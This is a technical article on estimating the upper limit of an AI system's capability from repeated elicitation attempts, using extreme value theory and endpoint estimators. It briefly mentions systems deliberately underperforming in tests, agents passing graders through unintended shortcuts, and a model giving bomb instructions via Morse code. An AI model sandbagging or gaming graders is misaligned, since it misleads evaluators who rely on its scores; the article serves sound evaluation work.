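# Estimating the ceiling of an AI system's capability from many elicitation attempts

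## What is being estimated, and why the best score seen is not enough

The capability ceiling of an AI system is the best score it could reach by any method in a stated class. Evaluators at AI companies, government institutes and research groups investigate it by giving the system tasks, scoring the results and varying the way they ask, since the same system can do much better under one set-up than another. After many attempts, they want to know how much higher the system could have scored than the best result they saw. Two branches of statistics address this kind of problem. Extreme value theory studies the largest values in a sample, and engineers have long used it to decide how high to build flood defences. Record theory studies how often a sequence of observations produces a new largest value.

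### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting an AI system to show what it can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators give a model tools such as a command line, generate several answers and keep the best, or write prompts that encourage the model to split up a task. They also place the model inside a scaffold, software that supplies tools, memory and repeated steps. A larger budget or further training can serve the same purpose. An elicitation method is a fixed combination of prompt, tools, scaffold, budget and any extra training, and an attempt is one scored run with that method.

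OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the method matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out without instructions. With the official scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. That scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and had the software summarise old messages instead of dropping them. The same model then scored 38.3% on the same games, using about a sixth of the output tokens (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

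There is weaker evidence for a larger jump. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 for Anthropic's model of that name, the highest verified score of any model as of July 24, 2026. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the makers of an open-source scaffold, reports 99.95% for the same model over 25 games. The two figures may not cover the same games, and the choice of games alone can change a score. GPT-5.6 Sol's headline score was 7.8%, for example, but it scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold. Even so, 30.2% was far below the limit of what Opus 5 could do on such puzzles.

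### Why evaluators want an upper bound

Developers often justify releasing a system by what it cannot do. The formal version of this reasoning is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) define an "inability argument" as the claim that an AI system could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) words it as the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm however people modify or use it.

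*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer picks a threat, for example that the system enables a technical non-expert to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice can. It then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real activity, sets a threshold score that matches the apprentice's level, and shows that the system scores below it. The developer must also show that the testers did not under-elicit, because a low score supports the conclusion only if nobody in the relevant group could have obtained a high one. Goemans and colleagues name two ways this claim can fail: the testers put in too little effort, or the system deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). As a partial remedy, they suggest setting thresholds low enough to leave room for later improvement. How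 much room to leave depends on the headroom, the distance between the best score seen and the capability ceiling. If the best score is 0.70 and danger begins at 0.75, the argument holds only when the headroom is below 0.05.

The class of methods does not have to include every possible method. Clymer and colleagues expect that red teams, the people who probe a system for dangerous uses, will usually miss the best scaffold for a task. A red team must instead argue that it is competitive enough with the likely attackers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that the class depends on the danger. For misuse by people, only capabilities that people can elicit matter. An AI system acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester found, which makes the class much harder to specify.

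To show that a system can reach some score, an evaluator needs only one successful attempt with one method. To show that it cannot, the evaluator would need every method in the class to fail on every possible attempt, and even ten thousand failures leave other attempts untried. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace that tests bound capability only from below, and Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can ever bound it from above. Philosophers make a related point by distinguishing competence from performance. As *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains, competence is having a capability and performance is displaying it, so a failed performance does not imply that the competence is missing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that provided bomb-making instructions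 to users who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release.

Statistics cannot remove the asymmetry, but it can replace the claim "no attempt will ever reach this score" with a weaker one, that the score is improbable or impossible under certain assumptions. An evaluator can then examine those assumptions.

### Three quantities that share the name "ceiling"

Evaluators use the word "ceiling" loosely. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, asks for "accurate capability ceiling estimates" in place of scores at one fixed budget. There the concern is how far success rises as the budget grows. Elsewhere the word can refer to any of three quantities:

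- The best score expected in a stated number of attempts, say the next 100, with a given method.
- The endpoint, which is the highest score that the method can produce at all, however many attempts anyone makes.
- The capability ceiling, which is the best score under any method in a stated class.

A made-up test of ten puzzles, scored by the share solved, shows how far the best score seen can be from the system's ceiling. With scaffold A, the system can only read and write text. It has a 50% chance of solving each of six puzzles, independently, and no chance of solving the other four, which require running a program. Scaffold B adds a programming tool, which gives the system some chance of solving each of the ten.

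| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Best score expected in 10 attempts with A | 0.48 |
| Best score expected in 100 attempts with A | 0.58 |
| Endpoint with A | 0.60 |
| Capability ceiling over A and B | 1.00 |

More attempts with A bring the best score closer to 0.60 but never above it. A million attempts would let us estimate that endpoint almost exactly, but their scores would give no evidence that a different scaffold could reach 1.00.

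A limited token budget can produce the same gap in real tests. "The Last Ones" is a simulated computer network that AISI uses for attack exercises, and it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested finished the exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who repeated attempts at 10 million tokens would probably have been sampling from a distribution whose upper endpoint was below completion. AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound if the curve of score against budget is still rising at the largest budget tested. Even a generous budget does not widen the range of methods tested. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens and up to 999 submissions per run. They describe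 their results as a lower bound on what simple, general methods can elicit, because they did not tune a scaffold to each benchmark.

Differences between scaffolds are easier to document than differences between endpoints. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, making three attempts at each question. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded attempts affected by a software defect, and by 14 points when failed runs counted as wrong answers. Accuracy measured with one scaffold is clearly not a fixed property of the model. But these are average accuracies, and over hundreds of attempts a scaffold with a low average might solve the same questions as a better one, in which case the two would share an endpoint.

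The limit applies to careful estimates too. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) estimate how well the best possible prompt would perform, and they state that the figure covers only prompts that their sampling process could produce but has not yet drawn.

### The terms needed to reason about a maximum

An attempt distribution gives the probability of each score when an evaluator runs a fixed method, or a fixed mix of methods. Its distribution function, F(x), is the probability that an attempt scores x or less. With scaffold A, an attempt reaches 0.60 only by solving all six feasible puzzles, which happens once in 64 attempts on average, so F(0.50) is 63/64. A quantile is the lowest score at which F reaches a given probability, so at least 95% of attempts score at or below the 0.95 quantile. The endpoint is the lowest score at which F reaches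 1.

The sample maximum is the largest of the n observed scores. Its behaviour is simplest when the attempts are independent draws from one distribution, F. Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds for another, so it fails if the evaluator lets the system keep notes between attempts. F must also stay the same throughout, which it doesn't if the evaluator rewrites the prompt after each failure.

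If both hold, the maximum stays at or below x only when every attempt does, and the probabilities multiply:

P(maximum of n attempts ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

The probability that ten attempts with scaffold A all miss 0.60 is therefore (63/64)¹⁰, or about 85%. For a hundred attempts, it is about 21%. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reviews the theory built on these definitions, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the product formula to the chance that the riskiest of n user queries passes a danger threshold.

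When scores contain no error, the sample maximum can underestimate the endpoint but never overestimate it, because no single score can exceed the endpoint. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a similar shortfall into a model of safety testing. They estimate how dangerous a system is by the highest level of danger that any test detects, and they assume that tests for levels beyond the true one always fail. A rate r describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. If r is constant and the true level is well above the bottom of the scale, their formula gives an average shortfall of 1/r. Doubling the sensitivity therefore halves the average shortfall, but the estimate still errs only on the low side. If a grader accepts wrong answers, the maximum can also be too high, since one false success can put it above anything the system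 can really do.

### The running example

The calculations from here on use one made-up data set. Evaluators run an AI system 2,000 times on a task scored from 0 to 1, with 250 attempts on each of eight scaffolds, and record the attempts in time order. A hundred of the scores are above 0.60. The generalized Pareto distribution is the standard model for how far scores exceed a high threshold. Fitted to these hundred scores, it has a scale of 0.05 and a shape of −0.25, which will both be used to estimate the endpoint.

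The first calculations pool the eight scaffolds, as if each attempt began with a random pick among them. The pooled endpoint is the highest of the eight scaffolds' endpoints, though each scaffold supplies only an eighth of the attempts. Later calculations separate the scaffolds, because pooling hides differences between them and ignores any trend over time.

Of the 2,000 scores, 5% exceed 0.60, so 0.60 is roughly the 0.95 quantile. Ten fresh attempts from the same mix would have about a 40% chance of passing it at least once. If the attempts are independent draws from one distribution, an evaluator can be 95% confident that a fresh attempt has at most a 0.15% chance of beating the best of the 2,000 scores, because a larger chance would very likely have produced a higher score already.

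This limits how often a better score would turn up, but not how much better it could be. The rare attempts above the present best might beat it by 0.01, or they might reach 1. To choose between these cases, an evaluator has to assume something about the shape of the distribution beyond the data. Saying anything about a ninth scaffold requires an assumption about methods that nobody has run. The question is which of the three quantities an evaluator can estimate statistically from such a set of attempts, and under what assumptions: the best score in a stated number of further tries, the endpoint, or the capability ceiling.

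## Collecting and scoring attempts so that their maximum means something

Evaluators estimate any of the three quantities from a list of scores, and the highest scores are easily distorted. A high score can come from a lucky guess, a leaked answer or a mistake by the grader, which is the answer key, program, model or person that scores an attempt. A crash can also cut short what would have been the best attempt. Evaluators can prevent or at least detect much of this, mostly through decisions they make before the first attempt.

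### What counts as one attempt

It can be unclear what counts as one attempt, because a single attempt may include many guesses. In UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study from October 2025, nine models made ten attempts at each of 71 security puzzles, or 6,390 attempts in all. The model had to find and submit a hidden string of text, called a flag. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. Within those limits it could submit as many flags as it liked, so each result was already the best of many possible guesses. One model called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, about 85 times per attempt, though largely to enter refusals.

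Counting submissions instead of runs would give a far larger sample, but its entries would depend heavily on each other, and "the best of the next 100 attempts" would mean something much weaker. Similarly, when a method generates twenty answers and keeps the best, the batch of twenty is one attempt. A workable rule is that an attempt starts from a clean state, follows one method until it meets a stopping rule fixed in advance, and yields one score.

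### Varying the methods and repeating each

The main documented procedure is the protocol AISI released in July 2025. Before an elicitation experiment, its researchers establish a baseline to compare other methods against, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against data leakage, where information about the test reaches the system or the people tuning it. During the experiment, they check that the model uses its tools properly, fix egregious failures and work through the prompting techniques that might help. Afterwards, they report both the methods that worked and those that failed.

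AISI's stated reason for reporting failures is to save colleagues from repeating them. Reporting them also matters for estimating a ceiling, because a best score of 0.70 from 250 attempts is different evidence from the same score from 2,000. Pilot attempts should be left out of the count, since the evaluators changed the method after seeing them.

With a fixed budget, adding a method leaves fewer repeats of the others. In the running example, each scaffold's 250 attempts put only about twelve scores above its 0.95 quantile, which is little evidence about the top of its distribution. Running a single scaffold 2,000 times would give about a hundred such scores but no information about the other seven scaffolds. Repeats are more useful than variety for estimating the endpoint of a known method, but the reverse is true for estimating the capability ceiling.

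The order of the attempts matters too. If the evaluators finish all 250 attempts with one scaffold before they start the next, and the company that runs the model updates it halfway through, the effect of the update will look like a difference between scaffolds. Running the attempts for all the scaffolds in a shuffled order avoids this.

### What to log

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) write that logs usually include timestamps, token counts and error codes. They advise analysts to also know the model's settings, scaffold, tools and prompts. An estimate based on the highest scores needs a little more information than this.

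| Entry | Why the estimate needs it |
|---|---|
| Time and place in the sequence | A trend over time breaks the assumption of one fixed distribution |
| Model version, prompt, scaffold, tools and settings | Each score has to belong to a known method |
| Token limit and tokens used | Some runs stopped only because of the limit |
| Reason for stopping, with any error code | A crash or refusal is weak evidence about ability |
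| Earlier attempts that this one could draw on | Such attempts are not independent |
| Full output, grader version and every score | Someone may have to grade the attempt again |

Evaluators who revise a prompt or scoring rubric between runs should record what they changed, why, and how the results differed, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes.

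Each failure should be recorded with its cause. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests advanced models, separates "spurious" failures, such as refusals, crashes and wrongly set token limits, from "real" ones, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. It lets evaluators either fix the cause of a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success may suit a cautious safety rating, but a ceiling estimate should use the rerun, because the assumed success is a score that nobody observed. In the UK AISI case study, one model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, and the team concluded that it could not say whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had not tried.

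Academic papers rarely record this much. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched the OpenAlex catalogue for papers on large language models dated January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 records, 18,574 met their conditions, chiefly that the paper tested a named model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. A language model extracted details from each title and abstract, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers with a machine-readable copy. Two people independently coded a sample to check the extraction.

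Most of the full texts (71.9%) described the prompting strategy. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to them. Of the 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) gave every setting that applied to their model, and the share was 3.0% among papers from 2026. The date of the test appeared in 18.4%.

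The full texts cover about a quarter of the papers, and a paper may have chosen a setting well without reporting it. Missing dates also make one of the audit's results less certain. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, but that figure rests mostly on an assumed date of 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Most papers do not report which method produced the score, so published scores are hard to pool into one large sample of attempts.

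### What to hold back

METR advises evaluators to split their tasks before they begin into a development set, which they use to improve the elicitation method, and a test set, which they use for the final score. If the system does much better on the development set, the method is probably overfitted to those tasks. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not tested them in experiments, but splitting tasks this way is standard practice in machine learning.

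To check an estimated tail, evaluators also need attempts that they didn't use to estimate it. In the running example, they could set aside 50 random attempts from each scaffold and fit the tail to the other 1,600. If the fit implies that one attempt in a hundred scores above some level, about four of the 400 held-back attempts should score above it. Setting aside one entire scaffold is a harder test, because the scaffold then stands in for a method that nobody has tried. Either way, the evaluators have to choose what to hold back before they see the scores.

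### Why the score needs many levels

Extreme value methods use how quickly scores thin out towards the top. In the running example, 100 scores exceed 0.60. Under the fit, about 32 of those exceed 0.65 and about 6 exceed 0.70. An evaluator can extend this pattern to higher scores.

A pass/fail score on a single task shows no such pattern. Every score is 0 until the first pass. A long run of failures puts an upper bound on the system's estimated success rate, but it doesn't show whether the system came close each time or never understood the task. After the first pass, the maximum is 1 and cannot rise.

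Partial credit creates more score levels, for instance one for each stage of a simulated attack that the system completes. Scoring a whole set of tasks by the share solved also creates more levels. The levels have to be closely spaced near the top, since a rubric with steps of 0.1 would reduce the hundred highest scores in the running example to a few values. However, finer scores are usually less accurate, because partial credit often requires a person or a language model to judge, while a program can check a flag almost without error. NAAIMES warns against the opposite temptation to measure whatever a machine can score easily instead of the ability that matters.

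### Attempts that build on earlier ones

Evaluators trying to get a high score often deliberately make attempts depend on earlier ones, for instance by starting each attempt from the best solution so far. This is a sensible way to elicit more capability, but it means the number of attempts is no longer the number of independent samples.

Suppose the 2,000 attempts form 200 chains of ten, and within each chain the system keeps returning to nearly the same solution. The evaluators have something closer to 200 independent results. They can say with 95% confidence that a fresh attempt has at most about a 1.5% chance of beating the best score, which is ten times the limit for 2,000 independent attempts.

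If the attempts within a chain improve instead, early and late scores come from different distributions, and a single fit to all of them describes neither. The simplest fix is to treat each chain as one attempt with ten times the budget and keep its best score. That leaves only 200 scores, but they are independent results of a repeatable method.

### Runs that a limit cuts off

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that the true value lies beyond some point. A run that has scored 0.55 when its tokens run out is censored if further work cannot lower its score, because with more tokens it would have finished at 0.55 or higher.

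Whether anything is missing depends on what the evaluators want to measure. If the token limit is part of the method, the run's score is 0.55. If they want the ceiling for attackers with more money, they don't know what the run would have scored with more tokens, and larger budgets have raised scores in real tests.

If 60 attempts in the running example hit the token limit with scores below 0.60, anywhere from 100 to 160 attempts might have passed 0.60 with more tokens. Dropping those 60 could make the estimate worse, because if the best solutions take longest, it would discard the runs most likely to set a new maximum. Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs in their worked example, which looks for refusals, but they add that the right choice depends on the goal. For estimating a ceiling, it is better to keep such runs, mark them as censored and rerun a random sample of them with a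 higher limit.

### When the grader is wrong

A single grading error can determine the maximum, even when it barely changes the average. A grader that wrongly passes one failed attempt in a thousand raises the average pass rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. But over 2,000 attempts at a task the system cannot do at all, the same grader has about an 86% chance of producing at least one false pass.

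Finer-grained scores have the same weakness. If every attempt deserved exactly 0.60 and the grader's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average score would stay at 0.60, but the highest of 2,000 scores would be about 0.67. More attempts would push it higher, and a tail fitted to those scores would describe only the grader's errors. Grading mistakes can also lower the maximum, as with the faulty reference answers to some problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

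Some false successes occur because the system finds a way around the task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs a test in which AI agents must exploit a known software vulnerability. Under its revised rules, an agent fails if it gets the required outcome by other means, such as a generic attack that overloads the target. A system that finds such a shortcut can use it again, so the highest-scoring attempts may all be false successes.

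### Correct and incorrect answers compete for the top score

A grader that is accurate on average can still give its highest score to a wrong answer in a large set. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when this happens. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a problem, a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) scores them, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the final one. An evaluator who takes the highest-scoring attempt selects in the same way. The selected answer is correct only if the best-scoring correct answer outscores every incorrect one.

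Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and the scores of incorrect answers follow another with mean μw and standard deviation σw. To a first approximation, the largest of n Gaussian draws lies √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The two maxima meet when

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n)

Collecting the means on one side gives √(2 ln n) = (μc − μw) / (σw − σc). Squaring both sides, halving and taking the exponential gives the crossover:

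n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviation of incorrect answers is larger by 0.3, the exponent is 1/0.18, or about 5.56, and n* is about 259. For small samples the difference in means matters most. For very large ones the difference in spread takes over, and the chance that the top-scored answer is correct falls towards zero. The other combinations behave differently:

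| | Correct scores more spread out | Incorrect scores more spread out |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct mean higher** | Accuracy rises with n | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| **Incorrect mean higher** | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls with n |

n* is very sensitive to its inputs. A spread gap of 0.2 would raise it from 259 to about 268,000, and a gap of 0.4 would lower it to 23. The square-root approximation also overstates the largest of a few hundred draws. With exact Gaussian probabilities, the typical maxima in this example don't meet until there are about 2,300 answers of each kind. Yano and colleagues present n* as the scale on which incorrect answers catch up, not as the exact best number of answers. In their simulations, though, accuracy peaked close to it.

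They then tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of problems and language models, with 10,000 answers per pair. The problems came from three mathematics benchmarks and one programming-contest benchmark, and six reward models scored the answers. Correct answers scored higher on average than incorrect ones in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, they had both a higher average score and a smaller spread, the combination in which accuracy should eventually fall.

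Accuracy over all the problems nevertheless kept rising within the budgets tested. With the smallest reward model, it rose from 32.6% for 32 answers to 37.3% for 8,192. Accuracy fell only in a subset of cases, from 15.8% to 3.7%. In many of the other cases, the crossover may lie beyond 8,192 answers, or a Gaussian may describe the scores poorly. On one set of mathematics problems, one reward model's scores for correct answers passed a goodness-of-fit test for a Gaussian on only 47% of the problems.

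Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early that does not require knowing which answers are correct. As scores come in, software fits a mixture of two Gaussians to them and treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. Sampling stops once there are at least 32 answers, the lower-mean group has the larger spread, and the number of answers has reached the estimated n*. With a limit of 8,192 answers, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the compute for four of the reward models, and overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In the harmed subset for the smallest reward model, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%, about half the accuracy reached with 32 answers.

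Stopping early is poorly suited to estimating a ceiling, though it helps when a system must return a single answer. A stopping time that depends on the scores changes the sample, and fewer attempts leave less data for fitting the tail. It is better for evaluators to keep every attempt and regrade the highest-scoring ones.

NAAIMES recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. But in the running example, a random sample of 100 attempts would include only about five of the hundred scores above 0.60, and the tail fit uses all hundred. Evaluators should therefore regrade all hundred, along with a random sample of lower scores to catch good attempts that the grader marked down. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking closely at successes that took suspiciously few steps. CAISI gives several language models the intended solution and has them review each transcript.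 While developing the system, its staff began with criteria that flagged too much and removed the false alarms by hand. If ten of the hundred high scores turn out to be false, the evaluators have to correct all ten before they fit a tail, even if the best score is correct.

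## Estimating the endpoint from the highest scores

After correcting their highest scores, the evaluators can estimate the upper limit of the scores from this mix of scaffolds. To do so, they must assume a shape for the tail of the score distribution. Two theorems from extreme value theory justify this assumption under certain conditions.

### Two limit theorems

Statisticians describe the distribution of the sample maximum by shifting and rescaling the maximum as the sample grows, much as they do with averages in the central limit theorem.

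Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent scores from one distribution F. Suppose there are constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ for which the distribution of (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ settles down to a limit that is not a single point. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett (1928) and Boris Gnedenko (1943) showed that, apart from a further shift or stretch, the limit can then take only three forms, where α is a positive number:

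| Type | Limit distribution function | Endpoint of F |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)) | Finite or infinite |
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−α)), for x > 0 | Infinite |
| Weibull | exp(−(−x)^α), for x < 0 | Finite |

A single formula, exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), covers all three types. The tail shape ξ is positive for the Fréchet type, negative for the Weibull type and zero, as a limiting case, for the Gumbel type. The normal, exponential and lognormal distributions are of Gumbel type and have no endpoint, but some distributions of this type do have one, as Fraga Alves and Neves (2013) point out in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*.

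The limit does not always exist. With scaffold A in the ten-puzzle test, the maximum soon reaches the endpoint of 0.60 and stays there, so no choice of constants produces any of the three forms. The limit also fails to exist when a rubric has only a few coarse levels. Still, according to Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, it exists for a large majority of well-known distributions.

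August Balkema and Laurens de Haan (1974) and James Pickands (1975) proved a companion result for exceedances. If F meets the condition above, the amounts by which scores pass a threshold u follow a generalized Pareto distribution more and more closely as u rises towards the endpoint. For a score X and any positive amount y,

P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ depends on the threshold, and ξ is the same tail shape as before. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ).

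This second theorem is more useful here because an evaluator can fit its curve to all hundred scores above 0.60. The theorem about maxima would require many separate batches of attempts, each supplying one maximum. However, the evaluator has to choose the threshold. If it is too low, the curve may fit the scores badly, and if it is too high, few scores remain to fit. Evaluators should test the fit before relying on it, but the calculations below assume it is good.

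### From the tail shape to an endpoint

The sign of ξ determines whether the fitted tail has an upper endpoint. Among attempts that score at least u + y, the fitted curve implies a drop-off rate of 1/(σ + ξy) per unit of additional score. If ξ is zero, this rate is constant, so each extra hundredth of a point is as hard to gain as the last. If ξ is positive, the rate falls as scores rise, so very high scores are less rare than when ξ is zero. If ξ is negative, the rate rises until it becomes infinite at a finite distance above the threshold u, and the fitted curve allows no scores beyond that point.

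To find that distance, set the probability of exceeding y to zero. This requires 1 + ξy/σ = 0, which gives y = −σ/ξ, so

endpoint = u − σ/ξ

In the running example, the endpoint is 0.60 + 0.05/0.25 = 0.80. A higher threshold should give the same endpoint. If the curve holds above u, it also holds above u + v, with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξv. At a threshold of 0.65, the scale is 0.0375 and the endpoint is 0.65 + 0.0375/0.25 = 0.80.

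Small changes in shape move the endpoint a long way. The next table keeps the threshold at 0.60 and the scale at 0.05.

| Shape ξ | Endpoint | Scores above 0.70, out of 100 above 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 0.725 | 1.8 |
| −0.25 | 0.80 | 6.3 |
| −0.10 | 1.10 | 10.7 |
| 0 | None | 13.5 |
| 0.25 | None | 19.8 |

The last two negative shapes imply about 6 and 11 scores above 0.70, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet one puts the endpoint at 0.80 and the other beyond a perfect score.

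Suppose also that the two best scores in the running example are 0.742 and 0.728, which are typical values under the fit. The estimated headroom within the eight scaffolds is then about 0.06.

### How uncertain the endpoint is

When ξ is above −1/2, the standard error of its maximum likelihood estimate from k exceedances is about (1 + ξ)/√k. With a hundred exceedances and ξ = −0.25, the standard error is about 0.075, so a 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.40 to −0.10. If σ stays at 0.05, the corresponding endpoints run from about 0.73 to 1.10.

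This interval is crude. It includes endpoints below 0.742, a score that the system has already reached. It also treats σ as known, although the data constrain σ and ξ jointly: a more negative shape fits almost as well if the scale is larger. Allowing for this gives a large-sample standard error for the endpoint of

σ(1 + ξ)√(1 + 2ξ) / (ξ²√k)

which is 0.042 in the running example. The resulting interval, 0.72 to 0.88, is narrower, but it still includes impossible values. It is also symmetric, and the real uncertainty is not. The best score rules out low endpoints, while a slightly flatter tail allows very high ones.

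Profile likelihood avoids both problems. The likelihood of a curve is the probability density it assigns to the observed scores. For each of many candidate endpoints, the evaluator finds the curve shape that makes the scores most likely and records the logarithm of that likelihood. The 95% interval contains every endpoint whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest value. It cannot contain an endpoint below the best score, because any curve ending there would have a likelihood of zero, and it can extend as far upwards as the scores allow.

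If the hundred scores follow the fitted curve closely, the log-likelihood for an endpoint of 1.00 is only about 1.1 below the peak, well inside the interval, which extends up to roughly 1.5. The log-likelihood for a tail with no endpoint is about 2.7 below the peak, which is outside the interval. The evaluators would have some evidence that the tail has an endpoint, but they could not rule out a perfect score. To exclude 1.00 at this confidence level, they would need about 180 exceedances with the same pattern, or some 3,600 attempts.

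Studies of human lifespan provide a check on this reasoning. In *Is there a cap on longevity?*, Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) simulated 10,000 data sets of 513 lifetimes each from a generalized Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of −0.108 and an endpoint of 124.3 years. The estimated endpoints tended to be too low, with a long tail of high values. They concluded that symmetric intervals around such an estimate would be "extremely poor".

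### The main estimators

Maximum likelihood is one of several ways to estimate an endpoint. In the table below, X₁ is the best score, X₂ is the second best, and so on, and k is the number of scores above u.

| Estimator | Formula | Main requirement | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample maximum | X₁ | Correct scores | 0.742 |
| Robson and Whitlock | X₁ + (X₁ − X₂) | Scores spread evenly just below the endpoint | 0.756 |
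| Maximum likelihood | u − σ/ξ, from the most likely curve | ξ between −1/2 and 0 for the usual standard errors | 0.80 |
| Probability-weighted moments | u − σ/ξ, from two averages | ξ below 0 | 0.80 |
| General endpoint estimator | X₁ plus an average gap below u | A finite endpoint, with ξ at or below 0 | 0.760 |

The last two figures assume that the scores follow the fitted curve exactly, and for the general estimator this must hold down to the 200th-highest score.

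**The sample maximum** needs no model, but it approaches the endpoint slowly when the tail is thin. With ξ = −0.25, its average distance below the endpoint is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of attempts, so halving that distance takes sixteen times as many attempts. When ξ is below −1/2, high scores cluster near the endpoint, so the maximum approaches it quickly. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário, 2014) reports that in this range the maximum does about as well as an estimate based on moments.

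**Robson and Whitlock's estimate**, which D. S. Robson and J. H. Whitlock proposed in 1964, adds the gap between the top two scores to the best one. The reasoning is simple if scores are spread evenly just below the endpoint, which corresponds to ξ = −1. The unseen gap above the best score then has the same distribution as the gap below it. For a confidence level of 1 − α, the upper limit is

X₁ + ((1 − α)/α)(X₁ − X₂)

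At 95% the multiplier is 19, so the limit in the running example is 0.742 + 19 × 0.014, or about 1.01.

The method depends heavily on the assumption of an even spread. If ξ is −0.25, the point estimate falls below the endpoint about 94% of the time, compared with 50% under an even spread, and the nominal 95% limit covers the endpoint only about 81% of the time. A multiplier of about 77 would restore the coverage, but it would put the limit above 1.8. The method also uses only two scores, so a grading error in either can ruin the estimate.

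**Maximum likelihood** uses all the exceedances. The factor √(1 + 2ξ) in the standard error above reaches zero at ξ = −1/2. Below that value, the highest few scores carry so much information about the endpoint that the usual theory of standard errors no longer applies. The shape estimate remains usable further down. *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics* (Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana, 2011) describes it as approximately normal in large samples down to ξ = −1. If the search extends below −1, the likelihood has no maximum because it grows without limit as the candidate endpoint approaches the best score, and software may return that score. An evaluator could face this problem on a task where many attempts finish just short of a hard cap.

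**Moment estimators** replace the search for the most likely curve with a few averages. For the probability-weighted version, let I₁ be the average exceedance. Let I₂ be the average after multiplying the largest exceedance by 1/k, the second largest by 2/k and so on. Then

ξ = (I₁ − 4I₂)/(I₁ − 2I₂) and σ = 2I₁I₂/(I₁ − 2I₂)

Exceedances that match the running example have I₁ = 0.04 and I₂ = 0.0111, which give a shape of −0.25 and a scale of 0.05.

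Another moment estimator, from Arnold Dekkers, John Einmahl and Laurens de Haan (1989), uses logarithms. Let M₁ be the average of ln(X/u) over the exceedances, M₂ the average of (ln(X/u))², and V = ½/(1 − M₁²/M₂). The shape estimate is ξ = M₁ + 1 − V, and the endpoint estimate is u(1 − M₁V/ξ). The estimator works for a tail shape of either sign, but it requires positive scores, and adding a constant to every score can change the estimated shape.

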